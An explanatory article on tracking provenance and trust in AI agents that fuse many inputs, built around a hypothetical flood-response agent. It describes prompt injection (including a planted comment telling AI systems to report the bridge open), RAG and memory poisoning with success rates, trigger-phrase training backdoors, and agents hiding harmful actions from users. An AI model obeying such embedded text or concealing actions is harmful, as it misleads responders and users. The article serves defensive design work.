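# Tracking provenance and trust in AI agents that combine many sources

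## Why one bad input can spoil a combined picture

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing which tools to use and what to do with the results. In most agents today, a large language model (LLM) makes those choices. Many agents have to assess a situation from different kinds of input, such as a sensor reading, a database row, a web page, an email, or a note the agent wrote last week. Engineers call combining such inputs fusion. The word comes from work on sensors, where a device might merge camera pictures with Wi-Fi signals to fix its position indoors more accurately than it could with either alone. Developers give agents many inputs for the same reason, since the inputs fill each other's gaps and reduce uncertainty, provided the agent can tell which ones to believe.

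That condition causes most of the problems. A combined result is usually a single number or sentence, so a reader of "the bridge is open" can't tell whether it is based on a police officer's report or a stranger's joke.

A source, or feed, is anything that supplies information to the agent, such as a sensor, a website, a database, a person or another agent. A claim is a single statement about the world that a source makes or the agent derives. Fusion means combining claims from several sources into one estimate or account. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. According to *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, people can use provenance to judge the quality and trustworthiness of data. A trust label is machine-readable data, attached to a claim, that specifies how far the agent may rely on the claim and for what purposes.

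### A flood, twelve feeds and two questions

Suppose that during a flood, a county's emergency office runs an agent that has twelve feeds. The duty officer wants it to give up-to-date reports on how high the river is at the town bridge and whether the bridge is closed.

| Feed | What arrives | Who can put content into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gauge at the bridge | Water level every 15 minutes | The instrument |
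| Gauge upstream | Water level some kilometres upriver | The instrument |
| Weather service | Warnings and rainfall forecasts | Its forecasters |
| Satellite images | Flooded area, hours after each pass | The satellite operator |
| Traffic camera | A picture of the bridge approach every minute | The road authority |
| Police log | Dispatchers' entries on closures and incidents | Police staff |
| Road database | Official status of each road and bridge | Road authority staff |
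| Emergency calls | Transcripts of callers' reports | Any caller |
| Local news site | Articles, with readers' comments below | Journalists and any reader |
| Social posts | Text, photographs, video | Anyone |
| Partner agency's summary | An hourly digest by another agency's AI agent | That agent and, indirectly, its sources |
| The agent's own memory | Notes from earlier rounds | The agent and, indirectly, every other feed |

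The river has a height whether or not anyone measures it, and an instrument can measure it. But a bridge is officially closed only if someone with the power to close it has done so, which means it can be under water and still officially open.

The agent is hypothetical, but researchers have built systems that resemble parts of it. In *CrisiSense-RAG*, Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026) estimated the flooding and damage that Hurricane Harvey caused in Houston in 2017 from aerial photographs, Twitter posts, calls to the city's 311 service line, rain gauges and records of past losses. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes an LLM agent for urban drainage that checks public weather data every ten minutes, reading both official warnings and hourly rainfall estimates. The field is young, and the flood-forecasting agent in *Community HydroAgent* (2026) has so far run only in offline tests on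 past events.

### From inputs to a combined picture

The flood agent first collects its inputs. Some feeds arrive automatically, and the agent has to fetch others. The usual method for documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step selects documents that seem relevant to the question and a language model answers from them. In the Houston system, a query names a ZIP code and a time window, and the search returns matching posts, call records and images. Such a search needs to check only for relevance, and a false post about the bridge is as relevant as a true one.

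Next the agent extracts claims. A resident writes "brown water right up to the parapet and they've put cones across", and the agent turns this into two statements, one about the river's height and one about the bridge. This already involves interpretation, since cones across a road may mean a closure or a single blocked lane. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, the language model processes official warnings by aligning rainfall grades with a national standard and helping to turn the text into structured data. The Houston system adds another step, in which Xiao and colleagues had a model caption each of 3,507 aerial image tiles so that a text search could find them. An error in a caption can therefore determine whether anyone looks at the image.

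The agent then matches claims about the same thing. The police log gives a road number, while the resident writes "the bridge by the mill". One gauge may measure height above the riverbed and another above sea level. Location is often missing. Xiao and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 1% of tweets carry a location tag. If the agent makes a bad match, it can apply a true claim about one bridge to a different bridge, where the claim is false.

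After matching the claims, the agent combines them to estimate the river's height, perhaps with a margin of error, and to judge whether the bridge is open or closed. It stores these results in its memory, then tells the duty officer, updates a public map or reroutes ambulances. Fifteen minutes later it starts again, and the stored results are now among its inputs.

A wrong claim gets harder to find as it moves along this chain, because each step can lose information that would have exposed it. Extraction can lose the sarcasm in a post, and combination can lose the list of inputs. Once "bridge open" is in memory, it looks the same whether it came from the police log or a reader's comment, and the agent may use it to judge the next police entry.

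Checking the final answer does not fix this problem. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it. They also distinguish influence from support. A false note in memory can cause an agent to act without providing any support for the action, so a list of everything the agent read before answering does not show which items supported the answer.

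### One stream of text

A person at the duty desk easily keeps the feeds apart because the police log is on one screen and the social posts are on another. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the developer's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning all reach it as a single continuous stream. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

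The stream does have some structure. *Chat templates*, a guide from the AI model host Hugging Face, explains how software converts a conversation into tokens, often adding control tokens that mark whose turn it is. Developers use such role tags to distinguish the developer, the user, the model and tool output. The tags are meant to settle a piece of data's authority, meaning its power to direct or permit an action, rather than how likely it is to be true. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes giving every instruction an authority level, used to decide which one a model should follow when two conflict. An agent may follow a user's instructions, within limits, but may use a web page it has fetched only as information.

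Role tags are too coarse for the flood agent, though. Most of its feeds would arrive as tool output, so a gauge reading and a reader's comment would carry the same tag. Models also don't follow the tags reliably. Ye and colleagues argue that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so it can treat text written in a user's style as the user's own.

A single message may have no tags showing the source of each part. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies the common case in which someone pastes text into a chat and keeps typing below it. The writer knows where the pasted part ends, and the chat program may have recorded it, but the model usually receives one block of text. If the duty officer pastes a resident's email and adds "I think the east lane is still passable", the agent may record the officer's guess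 as the resident's observation.

A developer can put a heading such as "Police log, 14:10" above each item, and a model can use it, but the heading is also text, and a social post can begin with the same words. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish claimed provenance (the origin a text gives for itself), role-based provenance (a message's position in the conversation format) and authenticated provenance (an origin established outside the text). They argue that if the same words could have come from the police or from a stranger, the words alone can't show which, and a stranger who can write them gets whatever extra trust the model gives to the police. The model therefore has no built-in record of who said what that the agent could rely on.

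### Five ways for an input to go wrong

To keep one bad input from spoiling the combined picture, an agent has to label claims, weight them and propagate the labels. Labelling means recording, as each claim comes in, its source, its date and how far the agent may rely on it. Weighting means deciding how much each claim counts when several bear on the same question. Propagating means carrying the labels through every later step, including summaries, memory and messages to other agents. Each task can fail separately, and different faults in the inputs make different tasks harder.

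Suppose that at 15:00 the river level at the bridge is 4.2 metres and rising, and that the police closed the bridge at 14:10. If its inputs were accurate, the agent would report exactly that.

A bad input can be an honest error, as when debris jams the gauge at the bridge and it keeps sending 2.9 metres while the water rises. This fault is hard to handle because the gauge has been the best source on the river for years, so the agent should keep trusting it in general but reject this reading. The label (bridge gauge, 15:00) doesn't help, because it is accurate. The agent has to weight its sources, judging whether a rising reading from a gauge upstream, a camera picture and a few frightened callers, all vaguer about the height, should together outweigh one precise number.

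A deliberate falsehood also tests how an agent weights its sources, and is a harder test because somebody has chosen it for its effect. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a photograph that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services were delayed. The photograph was fake and suspected to be AI-made, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Stopping the trains was arguably still the right decision. An unverified picture can justify checking a bridge without justifying the belief that it is broken, and a fusing agent needs to be able to make that distinction. It also has to allow for a hoaxer who, unlike a jammed gauge,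 can choose the claim, the time and the feed, and will find social posts easier to reach than the police log.

A comment under the local paper's flood article might say that AI systems compiling flood reports must list the bridge as open and disregard the police log. This is prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in an input so that a language model treats it as an instruction. The danger is that the model may give the comment authority. Rating how likely the comment is to be true doesn't address this, since it hardly describes the bridge. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, separates reliability from authority for the company's Claude models. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool and doubt a low-quality website, but it should treat instructions found in either as information, not as commands. Likewise, the duty officer has the authority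 to reroute the ambulances but can still be wrong about the river. An embedded instruction tests how a system labels its inputs, because a single grade for trustworthiness cannot express both reliability and authority.

A value can become outdated without any error or malice. At 09:40 the agent looked up the bridge in the road database, found it open and wrote "bridge open" in its memory. The note was true then, but by 15:00 it is false, even if the agent fetched it from memory one second ago. Recording the time at 09:40 was easy, but that time has to stay with the claim for as long as the agent keeps it, so this fault tests propagating. Preferring the newest input would not be enough either, because whether a value is out of date depends on the moment the question is about. Xiao and colleagues wanted the peak extent of the Houston flood, and for that question the later evidence was misleading.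 Residents' reports and calls came in while the water was rising, whereas aerial images often showed the flood after the water had gone down.

The last fault is one report arriving by several routes. At 14:30 a resident sees a car cross the bridge and posts that the bridge has reopened. The car belonged to the police. The local news site repeats the post in its live coverage, the partner agency's agent reads the news site and puts "bridge reopened" in its digest, and the flood agent has its own note from reading the post at 14:45. At 15:00 four feeds agree with each other and contradict the police log. The resident made an honest error, but the repetition is a separate fault, because it would inflate the agent's confidence even if the resident had been correct. Copying on this scale is common. Xiao and colleagues started with roughly 24 million tweets and first removed the retweets, which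 made up about 57% of them. Removing retweets deals with copies that the platform marks as copies, but it would miss a journalist's paraphrase or another agent's digest, both of which look like fresh reports. Repetition is a test first of propagating, because the claim's origin has to survive each retelling, and then of weighting, because the agent has to count the claim only once. If the news site leaves out where it got the story, the agent cannot tell whether the four feeds come from four witnesses or one.

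## How inputs become false, hostile or faulty

An attacker may be able to make the flood agent report the bridge as open by posting a comment under a news article, without breaking into the county's computers. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security and sorts attacks by the access an attacker has when the attack runs. An external attacker can only change what the agent may later read, such as web pages. A user-level attacker can put text into the agent's prompt, and an internal attacker can reach components such as the agent's memory or model.

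Kim and colleagues also separate malicious instructions from malicious data, meaning false values or documents that contain no command. In an agent that combines sources, a filter can look for malicious instructions but usually has nothing to look for in malicious data.

### False readings from working instruments

A sensor can give a false reading because it has broken, like the jammed gauge at the bridge, or because someone has interfered with what it measures. Ship tracking is a well-documented example of interference. Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course to nearby vessels and tracking services. The position comes from the ship's GPS receiver. Civilian GPS signals usually have no encryption or authentication, so a transmitter that overpowers the satellites with a counterfeit signal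 can make the receiver compute a wrong position, which the transponder then broadcasts. This attack, called spoofing, requires a strong enough transmitter within range but no access to the ship or the tracking database.

In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched for similar interference in the position reports of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its earlier movement and flagged reports that were more than 5 kilometres off, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in half an hour were implausible, then looked for areas where many ships had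 episodes at the same time.

They found 31 such areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports corroborated 13 of the 22. One was off Port Sudan, where the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other vessels nearby appeared to jump onto a perfectly straight track in January 2025. The track followed the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the false track the *MSC Antonia* broadcast before it ran aground in May.

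As with the jammed gauge, an accurate provenance record would not have exposed these reports as false. Comparing the ships' reports would not necessarily have helped either, since a dozen vessels sent matching ones and a single transmitter probably caused them all.

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because it drowns out the satellite signal and causes gaps in the data, whereas a spoofed receiver still seems to work. Raymaker and colleagues could detect spoofing because the false tracks were physically absurd. They describe their figures as a lower bound, and their method misses shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference with a single ship. The bridge gauge's false reading of 2.9 metres would pass a comparable test because it is an ordinary height for the river.

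Sometimes the source's owner is the attacker. Raymaker and colleagues also found ships, mostly oil tankers linked to sanctioned entities, that had probably broadcast false positions to hide where they were, which protecting the GPS signal would not prevent.

### Planted documents

An attacker who wants to corrupt an agent's answer through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs to get a document into the collection the agent searches, for example by editing a wiki page or uploading a file to a shared folder. The search then has to select that document, and the model has to rely on it over the other text it is given.

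*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) showed that attackers could meet both conditions by planting five texts for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. Each text combined a passage asserting the wrong answer with wording that made the search likely to select it. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and datasets. But the systems retrieved only five texts per question, so the planted texts could be all the model saw. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when honest sources contradict the false one, which is the flood agent's usual situation.

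Korn tested that case by planting a single document per question. The test ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in four RAG designs on 921 factual questions, with a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn kept only questions for which the search normally returned a passage with the correct answer in its top ten results. Each planted document asserted a wrong answer. It also claimed that many outdated sources gave the other answer and that the latest data had corrected them.

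In the simplest design, the model reads the ten retrieved passages and answers in one step. The planted document changed 81.9% of the answers this system had got right without it. The figure was 24.4% for the most resistant design, a recursive language model, in which the model writes small programs to examine a much larger set of passages on the topic and can check them against each other. Both designs answered about 92% of the questions correctly without an attack, so the gap doesn't come from one being better at the task.

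Korn also planted plainly written false passages that made no claim about outdated sources, to test what made the attack more effective. In three of the four designs, once the search had selected the planted document, most of the advantage came from its framing rather than from wording that helped the search find it. The framing affects which sources the model trusts. It would work well during a flood, since an honest resident might also write "earlier reports of a closure are out of date" after a real reopening.

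More deliberation did not reliably help. Another design gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. It seemed to detect contradictions most often, but it gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had planted anything. Korn warns that this may be partly because the design differs from the original debate system.

These rates probably don't apply directly to live events. The questions concerned settled facts, many of which GPT-5-mini may have learned in training, and that knowledge could help it reject a false passage, but it can't have learned in training whether a bridge closed this afternoon. On the other hand, the attacker knew each question and its correct answer in advance, and someone spreading a hoax during a flood may not have that information.

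### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt the model before anyone builds an agent with it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone whose pages they collect has some influence over the training data. This form of data poisoning leaves nothing suspicious in the agent's feeds, because the fault is in the model that processes them.

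Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to the training data. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

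The attack worked reliably at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of documents an attacker needed therefore stayed roughly constant as the amount of clean text grew.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to implant and to notice. The experiment does not show whether so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as believing a particular website, or whether the pattern holds for the much larger models in current agents. An attacker also can't use training data to plant a claim about one afternoon's flood, because training happens before the flood. For the flood agent, the more realistic worry is a lasting bias in how the model treats certain sources or phrases, which would affect its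 handling of all twelve feeds at once.

### Instructions hidden in content

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues drew attention to an attack they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places hostile instructions in material that a model will read while helping somebody else. Most earlier work on prompt injection had concerned users who typed such instructions into a chat. They showed that the indirect attack worked on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attacker has to control only some of the text that the agent will read, and the user may never see that text.

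The largest public measurement comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the attacker could fill in one part of the material it read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

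Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Dziemian and colleagues also found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families, so an attacker may not need a new strategy for each target.

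The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But these are rates per attempt, and attackers kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition. An attacker could post 100 comments in a public comment section, and if each had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 39%.

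The models in that competition date from 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, with scenarios that included data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. But it found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

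Competitions of this kind mostly check for harmful actions, because software can verify that an agent sent an email or changed a file. People who investigate events from public material have to worry instead that the writer of a hostile page could influence how an AI tool selects and summarises evidence, as the investigator Dekens warns in *When the Source Attacks Back* (2026). Their field, open-source intelligence (OSINT), involves reading large numbers of websites, leaked documents, chat archives and spreadsheets, many of them from people with an interest in the outcome. An investigator may now ask an AI tool to go through this material first.

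The instructions Dekens describes include treating a source as reliable, leaving out certain names and no longer looking for contradictions. None of these requires the agent to take an obviously harmful action. In Dekens's scenario, the investigator asks for the main people, places and links in a hundred pages and gets a tidy summary that omits one inconvenient post. A team may then spend days on the wrong person. Such an omission is harder to measure than a forbidden payment because someone would have to know what the summary should have contained. One of the competition's scenarios comes close, though, because the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary.

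The flood agent does much the same work as Dekens's investigator. Developers can restrict what an agent does after reading untrusted text, for instance by preventing it from rerouting ambulances on its own. But that restriction would not stop the agent from writing "no reports of closure" in a briefing that is missing a police entry.

### Poisoned memory

All the attacks on an agent's reading described so far need hostile material to be present when the agent answers. Memory removes that requirement. If an agent saves a false note from a web page on Monday, the note will still be there on Friday even if the attacker deletes the page on Tuesday.

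Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning among the internal attacks, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's components. Other researchers have poisoned memory with less access, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes several of their attacks. AgentPoison requires the ability to write to the stored collection, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time after corrupting under 0.1% of the entries. With MINJA, the attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries. With eTAMP, the attacker never contacts the agent and only alters a web page that it visits.

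Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assumed an outside attacker of this last kind and identified six classes of attack. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. Each of their 3,240 test cases contained one hostile payload, placed in a source such as a file, an email or a web page. After the agent finished its task, a second model checked whether the attacker's message had entered the agent's memory. The researchers asked a related question in a new session to see whether the stored message affected the agent's behaviour.

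| Class of attack | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored / then used | HERMES: stored / then used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command insertion | An order to remember something | 18.3% / 44.2% | 42.7% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes" | 67.9% / 13.8% | 76.0% / 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One message repeated until it seems important enough to keep when the agent condenses its history | 45.1% / 11.3% | 85.2% / 69.9% |
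| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement that looks like useful knowledge | 8.3% / 5.9% | 64.5% / 42.1% |
| False precedent insertion | A made-up record of a task that went well | 31.7% / 11.7% | 73.3% / 35.5% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step in a task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% / 61.7% |

The "then used" figures cover only cases in which the message had entered memory, so the chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of the two percentages. For a false statement, that chance is about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw. For a conditional command, it is about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw.

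Since both systems used the same model, these differences come from how the agents handle memory. HERMES saves information more readily and loads it at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison. Their figures come from one model, so others may behave differently. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers supplied the payload as a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data, but this was not enough to keep hostile content out of memory, where the label can easily disappear.

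False precedents and harmful procedures are a particular concern in an agent that runs every fifteen minutes. Suppose the flood agent stored a fabricated record that, when the police log and social posts conflicted during the last flood, it followed the posts and this turned out well. That record could affect how the agent handles every later disagreement between those two feeds, even though it contains no information about the bridge's current condition.

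### Why a false fact is hard to screen for

An injected command usually looks out of place. A flood article has no ordinary reason to contain an order to an AI system, so a filter can search for imperative verbs, references to memory or text addressed to a machine. But a false report can have exactly the same wording as a true one. "The bridge reopened at 14:30" is true on some afternoons and false on others, so a filter that checks only the wording will either accept the false report or reject the true one.

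Dash and colleagues ran four prompt injection detectors on their memory attacks. They grouped the payloads into those with detectable signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, and those that resembled legitimate content. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, caught 84.4% of the payloads with detectable signs but only 42.5% of the others. PIGuard caught 51.7% and 18.3%, respectively. The other two detectors also caught more of the payloads with detectable signs, but they flagged about half of all harmless inputs. During a flood, filtering reports with either of them would discard many true ones.

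Giving the detectors examples of the new attacks helped only a little. After retraining, PIGuard caught 46.7% of the payloads that resembled legitimate content, but its detection rate for more obvious payloads fell to 48.3%, and it wrongly flagged 5.3% of harmless inputs, up from 0.3%. PromptArmor's overall detection rate dropped slightly after adaptation. Dash and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is structural and that more training examples won't remove it.

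False facts don't always do more damage than hidden instructions. On OpenClaw, plain false statements entered memory less often than any other kind of payload, and a command can cause an agent to act in ways that a false statement can't. But a system that removes every hidden instruction will still accept the resident's mistaken post, the jammed gauge's reading of 2.9 metres and a ship's false position. Rejecting any of them requires information from outside the message, such as who sent it, whether the sender could have known, and what other sources reported at the time.

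## Recording where each claim came from

An agent can check who sent a message, and whether the sender could have known what it says, only if it saved that information when the message arrived. Suppose the police log reaches the agent as scans of handwritten pages, which a text recognition program transcribes. For the entry about the bridge, the agent would need to store the following.

| What to store | Example | Purpose |
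| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Police dispatchers' log | Looking up how often the source has been right |
| Channel | Scan sent over the county's internal network | Telling the police from someone who imitates them in a post |
| Time observed | 14:10 | Judging whether the claim is still current |
| Time received | 14:22 | Working out what the agent knew when it wrote an earlier report |
| Exact passage | The scanned page and the entry's position on it | Checking the agent's interpretation |
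| Transformations | Transcription at 14:23, then a language model's extraction of "bridge closed" at 14:24 | Finding the step that introduced an error |

The software around the language model has to fill in these fields, because text that the model reads can include a false origin. It also has to record when an observation was made separately from when it arrived. A satellite image taken at noon may arrive at 15:00, and an agent that stored only the arrival time would treat it as the newest picture of the flood.

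US intelligence analysts keep similar records under Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They must give the information's originator, its date, and an identifier that leads to exactly one source. They should cite the most original usable source, so the flood agent would cite the resident's post rather than the news article that repeated it. Analysts must point out when information is much older than the document containing it. If a source might change or disappear, as a web page can, their agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. According to Pangea Research, a companion standard covers the citation of social media posts and the use of AI tools.

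### Linking the records into a history

Separate records are more useful when software can trace a conclusion back through them to its inputs. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a standard vocabulary for this, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a scanned page or a claim. An activity, such as transcription, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

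Relations connect the three types. In the flood example, the transcription activity used the scanned page and generated a text, the text derives from the page, and the recognition program is responsible for the transcription. The dispatcher who wrote the entry acted on behalf of the police.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", something that changes can be recorded as several entities. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can count as two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, the flood agent should record the road database at 09:40 and at 15:00 as separate entities. Otherwise, a claim based on the morning version would appear to come from the current one.

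PROV also separates using something from deriving a result from it. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The painter has used the paint, in a loose sense, but the finished picture does not derive from it. The standard lets whoever writes the record determine which inputs influenced the result. That is easy for a transcription program with one input, but not for a language model that has read twelve feeds.

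*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents. It added types for the agent, each tool execution, each model call, the prompt and the response. A model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a model to generate a response, and its record includes the model's name, provider and settings. Developers mark tools in their code and wrap the model in a recording layer, and the system captures the inputs and outputs as the agent runs.

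Souza and colleagues designed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. A physics simulation scores the options for the next layer, and a language model chooses one. The model takes its earlier choices into account, so a bad choice on one layer can influence all later layers. A user can search backwards from a faulty decision through the response, the prompt and the simulation to the sensor data, then forwards to everything the decision affected. The flood agent needs both searches, because its stored notes become inputs fifteen minutes later. The evaluation is preliminary, because they demonstrated the searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's. Their first version records only an ID and a name for each agent.

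A more basic limit is that such a graph connects a whole prompt to a whole response. If the prompt contained all twelve feeds, the graph cannot show which of them led the model to write "bridge closed". Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of evidence tracing. Software can log that a step used an input, but even detailed logs can't show whether the result depended on it. That requires an experiment, such as running the step again without the input, or a method that tracks influence during the run. A list of everything the model could see is still useful as an upper limit on what influenced it, which is how integrity labels use it. Developers can shorten the list by having the model extract claims from one feed at a time.

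### What a signature proves

The record is useful only if its first entry is correct, but a stranger may pretend to be the police. Digital signatures address this. The sender's software computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the message, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. A signed police log would give the agent what Kawada and Kellis call authenticated provenance, because a social post beginning "Police log, 14:10" could not imitate the signature.

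The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for content credentials, which are signed records for photographs, video and documents. A credential can state when and where a camera took a picture, what edits followed and whether someone used AI. A program can check that nobody has changed the picture or the credential since signing, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. But C2PA says that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

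The jammed gauge could attach a valid signature to its reading of 2.9 metres. The credential on a resident's genuine photograph of the police car crossing the bridge at 14:30 would also be valid, even though the bridge had not reopened.

A fake image can also carry a valid signature. In August 2025, Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera. The photographer Adam Horshack then used a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites went on accepting the fake images. An agent should therefore store what it checked and when, because a tool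 may report a signature as valid without checking whether the certificate has been revoked.

Credentials have gaps even when the cryptography works. An editing program that doesn't support them can crop a picture without updating its history, and anyone can remove a credential. C2PA advises against assuming that media without credentials are less trustworthy, which is sensible in a flood, when most residents' photographs probably won't have any. If a picture combines several others, its credential lists them but usually doesn't contain the originals, so a later reader has to trust the check made when they were combined. Likewise, the flood agent has to trust the partner agency's checks unless it can obtain the reports behind the agency's digest.

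The agent's history would also benefit from protection, since an attacker who can edit it can make a hoax look like a police entry. Wang and colleagues found no reports that the systems they reviewed signed their records or made changes to them detectable.

### Calculating trust in a derived claim

Most of the agent's claims depend on several inputs, and a list of those inputs is not enough to calculate how far to trust the result. Suppose "bridge closed" depends on the traffic camera (c), the police log (p) and the transcription of the log (t). The camera supports the claim by itself, but the log supports it only together with the transcription, because the agent can't read the handwriting. A list of c, p and t doesn't show which inputs support the claim alone and which are needed together.

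Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how to keep it. They gave each row in a database its own variable and recorded how a query combined the rows. When two inputs are alternatives, their variables are added, and when a result needs both, they are multiplied. The resulting expression is a provenance polynomial. For the bridge it is:

c + p·t

One of their examples has two results that both depend on rows r and s, so a list of inputs would be the same for both. The polynomial of the first is 2r² + rs, so the query can produce it in three ways, two using r twice and one using r and s together. The polynomial of the second is 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be worthless, the first result loses all its support, while the second still follows from s alone.

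To calculate with a polynomial, the agent replaces each variable with a value and chooses what "add" and "multiply" mean. The values and operations must form a commutative semiring. This means that order and grouping don't matter in either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction isn't required. Whole numbers qualify, and so do true and false with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

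Trust scores between 0 and 1 also form a semiring if addition means taking the larger value and multiplication means taking the smaller. Suciu (2026) calls this the fuzzy logic semiring in lecture slides on database queries. Suppose the agent gives the camera 0.3 because rain has blurred the picture, the police log 0.9 and the transcription 0.6. The log and its transcription together get min(0.9, 0.6) = 0.6, so trust in the claim is max(0.3, 0.6) = 0.6.

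The structure of the expression matters as much as the scores. If the agent wrongly treated all three inputs as alternatives, the result would be 0.9, and if it treated all three as necessary, it would be 0.3. The calculation also shows where more work would help. Raising trust in the police log from 0.9 to 1 changes nothing, but having a person check the transcription against the page and confirm it can raise the result to 0.9.

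Green and colleagues proved that, for the database operations they cover, evaluating the polynomial afterwards gives the same answer as carrying the scores through the calculation. The agent can therefore record the history once and try different scores later without repeating the calculation. In slides on the work, they explain that they wanted a data-sharing system to apply trust conditions based on provenance and to pass deletions on to whatever depended on the deleted data.

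The theorem does not determine which rule to use, and different rules give different answers. Taking the maximum ignores agreement, so the blurred camera picture does not change the result. If the scores were instead independent probabilities that each input was sound, the log and transcription would both be sound with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The chance that at least one route was sound would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.46), or about 0.68. This calculation needs care when one input appears in several terms, because those terms are not independent.

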